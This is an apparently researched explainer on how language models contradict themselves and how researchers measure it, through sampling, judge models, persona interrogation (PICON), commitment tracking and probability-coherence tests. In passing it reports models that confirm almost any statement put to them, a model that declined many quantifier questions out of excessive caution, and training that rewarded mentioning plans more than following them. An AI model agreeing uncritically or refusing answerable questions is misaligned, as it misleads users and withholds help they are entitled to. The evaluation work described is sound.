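Because of sampling, one set of conflicting replies could be a fluke. Suppose the examiner asks about each claim in 20 fresh conversations, and the model accepts T 19 times, q 18 times and r 17 times. If we pick one reply about each claim, and the draws are independent, the probability that the model accepted all three is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73.

About 73 per cent of such triples contradict. This figure depends heavily on how often the model accepts r:

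| Times the model accepts r, out of 20 | Triples that contradict | What the replies suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 73% | The model usually accepts all three claims, and they conflict |
| 10 | 43% | The model has no settled answer on r |
| 3 | 13% | The model usually denies r, and the conflicts come from stray replies |

If the model accepts r only 10 times, reporting that it contradicts itself 43 per cent of the time would be misleading. It usually accepts T and q, but it has no usual answer about which option is safer. The examiner can still criticise it for failing to conclude from T and q that r is false, but that is different from regularly asserting three claims that can't all be true.

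Twenty conversations are enough to tell a settled answer from a coin toss. A model with even odds of accepting r would accept it 17 or more times in only about one of every 780 such batches. But 20 conversations give only a rough estimate of the acceptance rate. If the model accepts r in 17 of them, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 64 to 95 per cent.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for separate conversations with an unchanged model, but not within one conversation, where earlier replies affect later ones. If the acceptance rates stayed the same in a single conversation, the model would accept all three claims between 70 and 85 per cent of the time. The lower figure applies if it never rejects two claims in the same conversation, and the higher one if its rejections overlap as much as possible. The rates might change, however, because the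 model may detect the conflict and change an answer.

A model's answers can vary even when the questions aren't designed to draw out a contradiction. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles was true. They asked each question ten times in identical words with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024, and ten times again with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times on 86.8 per cent of the hypotheses (72.9 per cent right and 13.9 per cent wrong), up from 80.2 per cent with GPT-3.5.

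SciTechDaily understated the model's consistency when it reported that ChatGPT gave consistent results in only about 73 per cent of cases. That figure is the share of cases ChatGPT got right all ten times, and it leaves out any it got wrong all ten times, which are also consistent.

Ten identical answers is a demanding test, because a model that accepts a claim 95 per cent of the time, as ours does with T, would pass only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). GPT-5 mini must have given nearly the same answer every time on most of the hypotheses. On some others the models were close to guessing, since Cicek says "there were several cases where there were five true, five false". A model's average noise level can hide questions like these, so the examiner has to repeat the actual questions about T, q and r. The study also covers only two models, both now out of date.

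Cicek and colleagues also found that in 2025 ChatGPT called most of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported true, and was right about only 16.4 per cent of them. They conclude that it strongly tends to confirm any statement it is given. A model like that might accept T, q and r one by one just because the examiner presented each as a statement. To check for this, the examiner should sometimes present the opposite claim, that A has lower risk than B. If the model accepts that too, it has no settled view about the risks.

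### Mistakes the examiner can make

The examiner may have invented one of the premises. Suppose the model said only that A was "a safer bet for most people", but the examiner wrote down q, which says "always". Reading q back to the model should catch this, but a model that agrees too easily will confirm it anyway. To test for this, the examiner can also read back a sentence that the model clearly didn't say. If the model confirms that too, its confirmation of q is weak evidence that q was its premise.

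An examiner can also accidentally add premises when working out what follows. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small model trained to check its logic with a solver. Before training, on a test problem about rabbits, squirrels and turtles, the model added premises saying that no animal belongs to two of these categories, and reached the unjustified answer "False". After training, it noticed that the solver rejected both the conclusion and its negation, which can happen only if the premises are inconsistent. It then tested the premises alone, traced the problem to its own additions, removed them, and answered "Uncertain". An examiner can do the same by running the final check only on the sentences that the model being questioned accepted. If the contradiction disappears, it depended on something the examiner had added. The model would have to accept that addition too, as with the colour of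 Arctic bears.

A word may also change its meaning between questions. "Risk" may mean the chance of losing money when the model confirms q, and the size of the worst possible loss when it answers the question about r. Option A could have the smaller chance of a loss but the larger possible loss, so the replies would be compatible. The questioner can define the word in every question, for example as "the chance of losing any money within five years", and run the whole series again, which makes any remaining contradiction much harder to dismiss.

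Unstated qualifications are harder to spot because people often leave them out. Someone who says that the safest option is best often means that it is best when other things are equal. Asking whether q has exceptions helps, but a concrete case is a better test. Suppose option B is slightly safer than A and pays half as much. If the model recommends A, it doesn't accept q as written. The examiner should try such cases before recording q, or a careless "always" will lead to contradictions that reflect only the model's loose wording.

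### Judges that misread the logic

A person can check three short sentences for a contradiction by hand. Researchers with thousands of transcripts often use a second model, called a judge, to check them.

Many models are bad at noticing contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test in which models read contradictory statements about the positions of places on an invented map. They had to either infer how two of the places were related or point out that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency in 15 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58 per cent and o4-mini in 99 per cent. Models that write out reasoning before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, generally did better.

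Size alone doesn't seem to help. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on long chains of inference, some with a contradictory premise. Five models trained to follow instructions, but not specially to reason, never detected the contradiction. They usually followed the chain to its end and answered "True". Two larger models of the same type, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, failed almost completely. Models trained to reason did better, but none reached the benchmark's threshold of 95 per cent.

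Even a judge told to look for contradictions can be unreliable. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, but in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) about one in ten of the models' contradiction verdicts changed when the two sentences were swapped. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly rejected answers in 10.8 per cent of cases and wrongly accepted them in only 0.9 per cent. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but left out details, so a judge like that could easily mistake an incomplete answer for a contradiction.

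Judges can also confuse reporting a claim with making it. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), several model agents planned a trip together, and a judge flagged agents for false claims that they had only attributed to a teammate. In one condition, such reports made up 54 per cent of the false claims in the agents' output. That figure comes from three other model judges, and a human check is still pending. A judge could easily make the same mistake with T, q and r. For example, a model that says "Some advisers say that B is safer" hasn't committed itself to r.

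Adding more judges may not fix the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested three language models on a set of medical answers, the models gave the same wrong verdict as another judge in 55.8 per cent of the cases where that judge was wrong. The expected figure for independent errors was 27.5 per cent.

Judges can do well on easier tasks. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) asked a model only whether an answer agreed with a known correct answer. In a sample of 100 judgments, the model recognised every answer that agreed, and 98.9 per cent of the answers it said agreed did agree. Finding a contradiction spread over many turns is much harder, so an examiner can't assume the same accuracy.

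The best precaution is to test the judge on sets of claims already known to be contradictory or consistent. For our example, these could include versions of T, q and r with different options and different words for risk, and similar sets with one claim changed so that all three can be true. Presenting the claims in different orders will show whether the verdict depends on the order. A person should also read a random sample of the verdicts, including some where the judge found no contradiction, to catch any it missed. A solver avoids logical errors, but someone still has to translate the sentences into formal notation, and a bad translation can create or hide a contradiction.

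### Interrogating a persona

Few systems carry out the whole procedure. Since 2023, "Socratic prompting" has mostly meant asking questions that lead a model to a better answer. The method has worked if the model corrects a mistake, so nobody needs to record which claims conflicted. Other systems have a model question a person. *Critical Inker* (2026) finds invalid steps in an essay and asks questions to help the writer notice them, while *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) uses a model as a tutor. An early exception is LM vs LM, a 2023 method in which one model cross-examines another to find factual errors.

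Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, built a system that comes closer to the full procedure. It examines persona agents, models that play particular people in place of human research participants. They took the idea from a declassified 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked connected follow-up questions, confronted people with outside facts, and made them tell the same story again.

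PICON divides this work among three models. A questioner first asks ten standard questions about topics such as age, work and family. It then asks 40 more, each based on the persona's earlier answers. After each reply, an extractor picks out claims that a web search could check. If a persona says that it teaches a course called CS 161 at Berkeley, the questioner looks the course up and asks whether the persona means the one on security. A claim counts only if the persona confirms that the search found the right thing, which guards against invented premises and changed meanings. At the end, the questioner repeats the ten opening questions, and an evaluator judges the whole transcript.

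The evaluator compares each reply with everything the persona has said before, so it can find contradictions that appear only when three or more replies are read together. One persona gave its spouse's full name, later said that the person with that name had died in 2004, and then said the marriage took place in 2018.

A persona that refuses to answer can't contradict itself, so Kim and colleagues combine two numbers. S_nc is the share of turns without a contradiction, counted after the first substantive answer, and S_coop is the share of turns with a substantive answer. The score for internal consistency is their harmonic mean,

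IC = 2 × S_coop × S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc),

which is low if either number is low. Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight systems, and put 63 people through the same interview. These are the averages for the people and for five of the systems:

| Group | Turns without contradiction | Substantive answers | IC | Same answer on retest, same session | Same answer, new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
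| Humans | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Humans have the highest IC because they answered more of the questions. Five of the eight systems had a higher rate of turns without contradiction, so the combined score doesn't show that all these personas contradict themselves more than people do. Anyone using such a score should report both parts.

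Retesting in a new conversation matters because the results can differ from those in the original one. The Twin 2K 500 personas repeated their opening answers 95 per cent of the time when those answers were still in the conversation and 79 per cent of the time in a new one. OpenCharacter's personas, by contrast, were much steadier in a new conversation than after 40 further questions. Kim and colleagues also repeated the test across sessions with the temperature set to zero, which switches off random sampling, and the questions in a different order. OpenCharacter's figure fell from 0.59 to 0.40, so a temperature of zero doesn't make a model's answers stable if the order of the questions can change them.

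PICON's components also make mistakes. On four transcripts that people had annotated, 81 per cent of what the extractor picked out was correct, and it found 73 per cent of what it should have. The evaluator's agreement with the human annotators was 0.83, compared with 0.89 between the annotators themselves. Human participants rejected 18 per cent of the extracted claims when the questioner asked them to confirm, so an examiner who skipped that question would hold people to claims they don't recognise.

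### Letting a person decide

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) reverses the roles: a human expert states a position, and a language model looks for tensions in it, meaning groups of commitments and denials that don't fit together. The expert can withdraw a claim, refine it, or contest the tension by arguing that there is no conflict. If the expert withdraws or refines a claim, the system records that the original combination was incoherent. If the expert contests the tension, the system drops it.

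Allen writes a tension as Γ |~ Δ, which means nobody can coherently accept everything in Γ while denying everything in Δ. Our example would be T, q, r |~, where the right side is empty because the conflict is only among accepted claims. The record contains only what the expert has endorsed. If the expert agrees that P leads to Q and that Q leads to R, the system doesn't add that P leads to R. Ordinary logic would allow that step, but experts often reason with rules that have exceptions, and a chain of such rules can lead to a conclusion they would reject. This is another reason for an examiner to ask the model about each step.

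In Allen's case study, the expert was a co-editor of PROV, a family of web standards for recording where data comes from. The model read a 350-word section of one standard, drew ten commitments from it, and raised seven challenges. The final record contained 19 commitments and nine accepted implications, and the expert had withdrawn one claim. Six of the seven challenges matched problems that the standard's designers had debated, according to a history that drew on 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences. That history came out in 2015, so the model may have learned about the debates in training. Allen calls the study "illustrative rather than evaluative".

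The human check catches only false alarms, which the expert can contest with little loss of time. If the model misses a real tension, nobody may ever notice. The arrangement also can't be used on a model just by putting it in the expert's place, because it would then be deciding whether its own answers conflict. A third party, preferably a person, has to make that decision.

### Keeping the record up to date

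During a long examination, the record of commitments has to change as the model concedes some claims and withdraws others. PERSUASIO, a debating platform built by Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, does this automatically. It uses rules that Henry Prakken set out in 2006, in the tradition of Hamblin and of Walton and Krabbe. After each turn, a model sorts every sentence into one of six moves:

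- "Claim" adds a statement to the speaker's commitments.
- "Since" adds the reasons that the speaker gives for a statement.
- "Concede" adds a statement made by the opponent.
- "Retract" removes one of the speaker's own commitments.
- "Why" asks for a reason and changes nothing.
- "Question" asks for an opinion or information and changes nothing.

The model then answers a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a new claim is already in the record and whether the speaker has just withdrawn anything. In our example, "I no longer think the lowest risk is always best" would remove q and therefore the contradiction. These questions cover duplicates, concessions and withdrawals, so an examiner would have to add a test for claims that can't all be true.

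Sorting the sentences is the weak point. On a test of 60 sentences, the models scored about 0.60 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Much of the error came from confusing "why" with "question", which doesn't affect the record because neither move changes it. But even without those two moves, GPT-4o scored about 0.75. If the model misses a retraction, the record will keep a claim that the speaker has given up, and a later check may report a contradiction that no longer exists.

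Robinson and colleagues built PERSUASIO, a platform for studying persuasion, and used it to run 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine set-ups of three language models. People paid to compare excerpts online ranked all nine model set-ups above every student for persuasiveness. The platform also decided a winner under formal rules, where a debater loses by withdrawing their original claim or conceding the opponent's. A student came first in that ranking, and students took half of the top ten places. But each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or withdrawn its claim, so the formal ranking partly measures how readily a model gives in. Robinson and colleagues warn that some models may be too deferential and others too stubborn.

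## How is inconsistency measured, and how much of it do current models show?

To measure how inconsistent a model is, researchers ask it many groups of questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. Some ask yes-or-no questions and count the groups in which the answers break a rule of logic. Others ask for probabilities and calculate how far these violate the laws of probability. In principle, researchers don't need the correct answers for either method, so they can use both even on questions about the future.

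Every model in the main studies from 2026 broke some of the rules. How often they did so depended heavily on the model, the wording of the questions, and whether the model could see its other answers.

### Counting broken rules

Three rules cover many of the yes-or-no tests:

- Negation: a claim and its denial can't both be true or both be false, so a model should say yes to exactly one of them.
- Implication: if P implies Q, a model that says yes to P shouldn't say no to Q.
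- Transitivity: a model that agrees that a golden retriever is a dog, and that every dog is a mammal, shouldn't deny that a golden retriever is a mammal.

The simplest measure is the share of groups in which the answers break the rule. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would break the same rule. A model that guessed by coin toss would break the negation rule half the time, the implication rule a quarter of the time and the transitivity rule an eighth of the time. A 20 per cent violation rate is therefore much better than guessing for negation but worse than guessing for transitivity.

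*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces a test with 350 families of questions, each made up of a basic question and four reworded versions. In one family, the basic question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One version replaces the rule with its logically equivalent contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining). Another asks whether the ground is *not* wet, so the right answer changes from yes to no. A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly.

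OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 per cent of the basic questions correctly but passed only 86.6 per cent of the families. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did equally well on the basic questions but passed only 60.3 per cent of the families. Some drop is unavoidable because passing a family takes five correct answers, but a model with an independent 98.9 per cent chance of answering each version correctly would pass about 95 per cent of the families (0.989⁵). Most of the drop must therefore come from the rewording. Putting a sentence into the passive had little effect on GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy, but the model answered both the basic question and the contrapositive correctly in only 72.4 per cent of cases.

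Those figures are for the models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate to 85.4 per cent. It left GPT-5.4's at exactly 86.6 per cent, because gains in three categories cancelled a collapse in another:

| Category (50 families each) | GPT-5.4, reasoning off | GPT-5.4, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies, such as inferring rain from wet ground | 84% | 98% |
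| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or", "not") | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws, for negating "and" and "or" | 100% | 100% |
| Inference in several steps | 100% | 100% |

One of the nested negation questions puts three negations in front of "cats are mammals", so the correct answer is no. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 failed 25 of the 50 families of this kind. It got nearly all the basic questions outside the quantifier category right, so most of these failures are probably real contradictions, in which the model answers that cats are mammals and then gives another answer implying that they aren't. But the cause may be trouble keeping track of the negations, just as a person can lose count of them while still believing that cats are mammals. An examiner can avoid this problem by asking plain questions.

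The collapse on quantifiers has a different cause. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in that category, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong. Each of the 40 failed families contained at least one of them. Since declining to answer isn't a contradiction, the 20 per cent pass rate reflects excessive caution more than inconsistency. Some of the caution might be justified, because in modern logic "All unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't imply that some unicorns are white. It would be worth checking whether any of the 50 families depend on an inference like this.

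Of the other three models, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 86.9 per cent of the families, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 89.4 per cent, and o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, came first overall with 96.9 per cent.

### Small models and the word "mammal"

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested twelve models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tests, called ProbCT, use the probability that the model gives to a word such as "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" and after "A golden retriever is not a", rather than asking the model questions. Because the probability is spread over many sensible next words, they adjust each word's probability upwards according to how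 many plausible alternatives there are.

They then calculate how probable it is that the rule holds. Let p be the adjusted probability of "dog" and q that of "mammal". Being a dog implies being a mammal, and the only way to break this rule is to accept "dog" and reject "mammal". If we treat the two predictions as independent, the rule holds with probability

1 − p(1 − q).

For coin tosses this comes to 0.75, and a model passes an example if its figure is higher.

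This scoring can favour a less accurate model. For example, a weak model with p = 0.3 and q = 0.4 scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82 and passes. A better model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 and fails, although it assigns a higher probability to both statements, which are true.

In the Gemma 3 family, the pass rate on implication fell from 79.7 per cent for the smallest model to 45.2 per cent for the largest, and on transitivity from 81.0 to 40.4 per cent. The smallest model usually gave the broader statement ("mammal") a higher probability than the narrower one ("dog"), as the rule requires, and the largest usually did the opposite. This is probably because people who write about golden retrievers call them dogs far more often than mammals, and a larger model predicts such habits better. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

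All twelve models did badly on negation, passing between 16 and 23 per cent of the examples. To pass, a model has to give one of the two statements a probability above one half and the other a probability below it. A model that gives "dog" a low probability after both "is a" and "is not a" fails. That is a defect in its predictions, but not a contradiction between commitments, because the model hasn't asserted anything.

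### How confident can a model be in claims that conflict?

A yes-or-no test treats a hesitant yes like a confident one. Asking for degrees of confidence gives more information, and there is a simple limit on how confident anyone can coherently be in claims that conflict. (Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability.) If n claims cannot all be true, then

P(C₁) + P(C₂) + … + P(Cₙ) ≤ n − 1.

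In every possible situation at least one of the n claims is false, so at most n − 1 are true. The sum on the left is the expected number of true claims, which is an average, so it can't be higher than n − 1.

Suppose an examiner asks the model that recommended option A how confident it is in each of its three claims. Its answers are 0.95 that A is the right choice, 0.90 that the right choice is always the one with the lowest risk, and 0.85 that B has lower risk than A. These add up to 2.70, but confidences in three claims that can't all be true should add up to at most 2.

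We can express the excess as a betting loss. Suppose the model buys bets at prices equal to its confidence. It pays 95 cents for a bet that returns one dollar if A is the right choice, and 90 and 85 cents for similar bets on the other two claims. The three bets cost $2.70. At most two of them can win, so the model gets back at most $2 and always loses at least 70 cents.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by the bettor's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that such a set exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Half of the proof is simple. If the probabilities are coherent, any collection of bets priced by them has an expected result of zero, so it can't lose money in every possible case.

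The loss measures how badly the model's stated confidences conflict, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. The loss is hypothetical, since a language model has no money and isn't offering to bet when it states a confidence of 0.95.

### The preface paradox

The limit of n − 1 becomes less demanding as the list gets longer. It allows an average confidence of (n − 1)/n per claim, which is 0.5 for two conflicting claims, 0.67 for three, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

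This helps with a puzzle that the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one. But long books nearly always contain mistakes, so the author also writes in the preface that this one surely does. The claims and the admission can't all be true, yet the author seems reasonable. If rational beliefs must always be consistent, the author has to give up either a well-supported claim or a sensible admission.

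The author's beliefs are consistent with the laws of probability. If the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The author should be about 63 per cent confident that there is a mistake somewhere.

Each of 100 claims can have a probability of 0.99 even if the claims cannot all be true, as long as any 99 of them could be true together. This happens if there are 100 equally likely situations, each of which makes a different claim false and the other 99 true. Every claim is then true in 99 of the 100 situations, and the probabilities add up to 99, the highest total possible for 100 claims that cannot all be true.

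A long list of a model's answers can therefore contain a contradiction without the model being irrational, if it is only nearly sure of each answer. An examiner who finds a contradiction should look for the smallest group of answers that still conflicts. If three of the 100 answers conflict on their own, the model's confidences in those three can coherently sum to at most 2, so being 99 per cent confident of each is badly incoherent. If removing any one answer ends the conflict, the model may be in the position of Makinson's author.

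### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence in models' forecasts by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. Combining these ranges in every way, except none or all of them, gives 14 events. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, the model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation.

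A computer then looked for the best set of bets against the model, using linear programming, a standard method for finding the maximum of a quantity under linear constraints. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ the amount staked on that event, with a negative amount for a bet against it. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

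The inner part is the lowest profit that someone betting against the model could make, and the program finds the stakes that maximize it. Without the one-dollar limit on the total stake, doubling the bets would double the profit.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock's price, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bettor who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the two separate events and a third against the combined one makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. The three claims about options A and B would yield about 23 cents per dollar staked, since the 70-cent profit requires three dollars of stakes.

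Andrews and Sarkar show that the profit also equals the smallest error that could explain the incoherence. If the profit is 0.01, moving each forecast by at most one percentage point is enough to make them all coherent.

All fifteen models were incoherent. The average profit was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 0.2 cents per dollar, and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at 20 cents. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between. Rounding could produce at most 0.005 cents, so it can't explain even the lowest figure.

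The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores, averaged over the events, between 0.197 and 0.216. This may be partly because nobody can predict daily stock returns very well. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but a coherent forecaster can be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

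### More connections and irrelevant remarks

To find out what makes incoherence worse, Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B alone. Adding questions that linked two stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day, raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.24 cents per dollar. Part of this increase is automatic, because an extra forecast can add betting opportunities but cannot remove any.

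They therefore also compared groups with the same number of questions. Each group contained eight events, four about one stock and four about that stock and another together. In the "linked" groups, the joint events covered every way one of the single events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. The probabilities in the "dispersed" groups didn't have to add up in this way. Linked groups gave about 0.1 cents more profit per dollar. In a similar comparison across two days, the difference was 0.2 cents, as large as the model's average profit in the original test.

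Irrelevant remarks could have a bigger effect. When Andrews and Sarkar inserted a note from the user before the question, some notes multiplied the profit by around ten. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one from a self-confessed novice whose gut feeling was "around 70%".

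A user's optimism might conceivably be evidence about the stock. If so, the model should raise its probability of a rise and lower its probability of a fall by the same amount, which would keep its forecasts coherent. But the user's gut feeling may make the forecasts incoherent by pulling every answer towards 70 per cent, including the answers to opposite questions. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 both to an event and to its opposite, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit by betting against both at those odds.

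Random variation doesn't explain these results. The model gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95 per cent of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only slightly. Its forecasts were usually incoherent when it received one question at a time, but showing it all 14 questions in one conversation removed almost all the incoherence.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

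Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same difference with questions about world events. They tested three requirements, with ten scenarios for each:

- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- Monotonicity: an event that includes another can't be less probable than it.
- Normalization: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1.

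Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three rules when the questions came in separate conversations. It gave a 3 per cent chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10 per cent chance of a death toll reaching "four figures". It gave Russia a 60 per cent chance of controlling at least 70 per cent of Donbas by the end of October 2026, and an 80 per cent chance of controlling at least 75 per cent. It put the chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 at 35 per cent, and the chance that it would not at 88 per cent.

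When the questions came in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and requirement had a violation rate above 50 per cent. When they came one after another in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. It also fell for the third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, which is older and doesn't write out reasoning.

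The high rates for separate conversations need careful interpretation. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, reasoning that a bettor can turn even a tiny one into a large profit by raising the stakes. Answers of 0.50 and 0.51 therefore counted as much as 0.35 and 0.88. Random sampling alone could have produced some of the deviations. In the monotonicity scenarios, each model forecast six related events, and a single pair out of 15 in the wrong order counted as a violation.

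Some of the paired descriptions also differ slightly in meaning. One pair uses "block" and "strike down" for what federal courts might do to restrictions on postal voting. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70 and 60 per cent are consistent, though the study lists them as a violation. Answers of 35 and 88 per cent for opposite events are still inconsistent, because they add up to more than 100.

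According to Filbry and colleagues, the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting common representation that would keep their answers consistent across separate conversations. The improvement within one conversation supports the first claim. When a model's answer of 35 per cent is already in the conversation, it only has to subtract that from 100 to give a coherent probability for the opposite event, so its coherence doesn't show that it has a settled view about Taiwan.

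### Does reasoning keep to its own steps?

A model can also contradict itself while working through a problem. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang et al., 2023) defines two kinds of consistency for this situation.

A model has hypothetical consistency if it can correctly predict its own output in another context. If it answers "6" to "What is 2 × 3?", it should also answer "6" to "What would you say if someone asked you what 2 × 3 is?"

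A model has compositional consistency if replacing a step in a problem with the model's own answer to that step leaves its final answer unchanged. For example, a model that answers 6 for 2 × 3 and 10 for 6 + 4 should also answer 10 for 2 × 3 + 4. If it answers 14, perhaps because it added 3 and 4 first, it has contradicted itself. The definition also requires the answer to the step to be correct. Chen and colleagues therefore count a model as inconsistent if it answers 5 for 2 × 3, 9 for 5 + 4 and 9 for 2 × 3 + 4, even though these answers agree with one another.

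They found poor results for both kinds in versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4. To test hypothetical consistency, they had models continue a text, then asked them to pick out their own continuation from five options. The three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than guessing, which would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The largest, davinci-003, succeeded between 26 and 37 per cent of the time, depending on the text and the length of the continuation. This test measures whether a model can predict its own behaviour, and a model can fail it and still give perfectly consistent answers about arithmetic. The experiments ran from August 2022 to June 2023, so they don't cover current models.

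*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to state their premises before reasoning. The model first writes how it understands the problem, then the facts it will use, and then a plan. If the plan for 2 × 3 + 4 is to multiply first and then add, reasoning that starts by adding 3 and 4 breaks the plan. A second model, QwQ-32B, judged whether the reasoning fitted the stated understanding, used only the listed facts, and followed each step of the plan in order.

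The smallest model trained was a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. Depending on the set of problems, its reasoning fitted the understanding in 97 to 98 per cent of cases, kept to the facts in 97 to 99 per cent, and followed the plan in 90 to 96 per cent. The accuracy of these figures depends on the judge. There are no comparable figures for ordinary models, because they don't declare a plan to check their reasoning against.

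Sun and colleagues' training results show that citing a plan differs from following it. In the last stage of training, they rewarded the model when the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appeared in its reasoning. On one set of competition problems, the share of cases with explicit references to the plan rose from 32 to 82 per cent, while the share in which the judge found that the reasoning followed the plan went from 95 to 94 per cent. The reward therefore mostly taught the model to mention plans it was already following.

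Sun and colleagues call this property "commitment faithfulness", but a model could follow its written plan exactly and still produce an answer that depends on something it never wrote down.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The same model can show different rates of inconsistency on the same questions, depending on how its probabilities are obtained. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model released in August 2026, on 160 problems that each had exactly one correct label out of three. They asked the model whether each label was correct and, separately, whether it was not correct. They measured the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply, which is close to the measure of belief that Hofweber and colleagues propose. They also asked the model to write down its probabilities.

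For each label, the probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to 1. The sums were off by an average of 0.293 with the first method and 0.122 with the second, and the two methods tended to err in opposite directions. Based on the first word, the model's answer was no to both the statement and its denial in 196 of 480 pairs and yes to both in 4. Its written probabilities favored yes to both in 47 pairs and no to both in 10.

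The amount of inconsistency measured also depends on which rule is tested. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for a label and its denial missed adding up to 1 by an average of 0.064, about five times what its random variation would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels missed by 0.141. Most of both errors arose because Jev gave each label slightly too high a probability, by about 0.05 on average. That excess counts once in the sum for a label and its denial, but three times in the sum for all three labels.

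The studies also measure different things in models of different ages:

| Study | Models | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Sarkar | Fifteen, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Guaranteed profit per dollar | $0.002 to $0.199 |
| Li and colleagues | Jev and Qwen3.8-27B | Average distance from 1 for a claim and its denial | 0.064 to 0.293 |
| Filbry and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B | Scenarios with any deviation, separate conversations | Mostly over 50% |
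| Gu and Chen | Seven set-ups of five models, used in April 2026 | Families with at least one wrong answer out of five | 3% to 40% |
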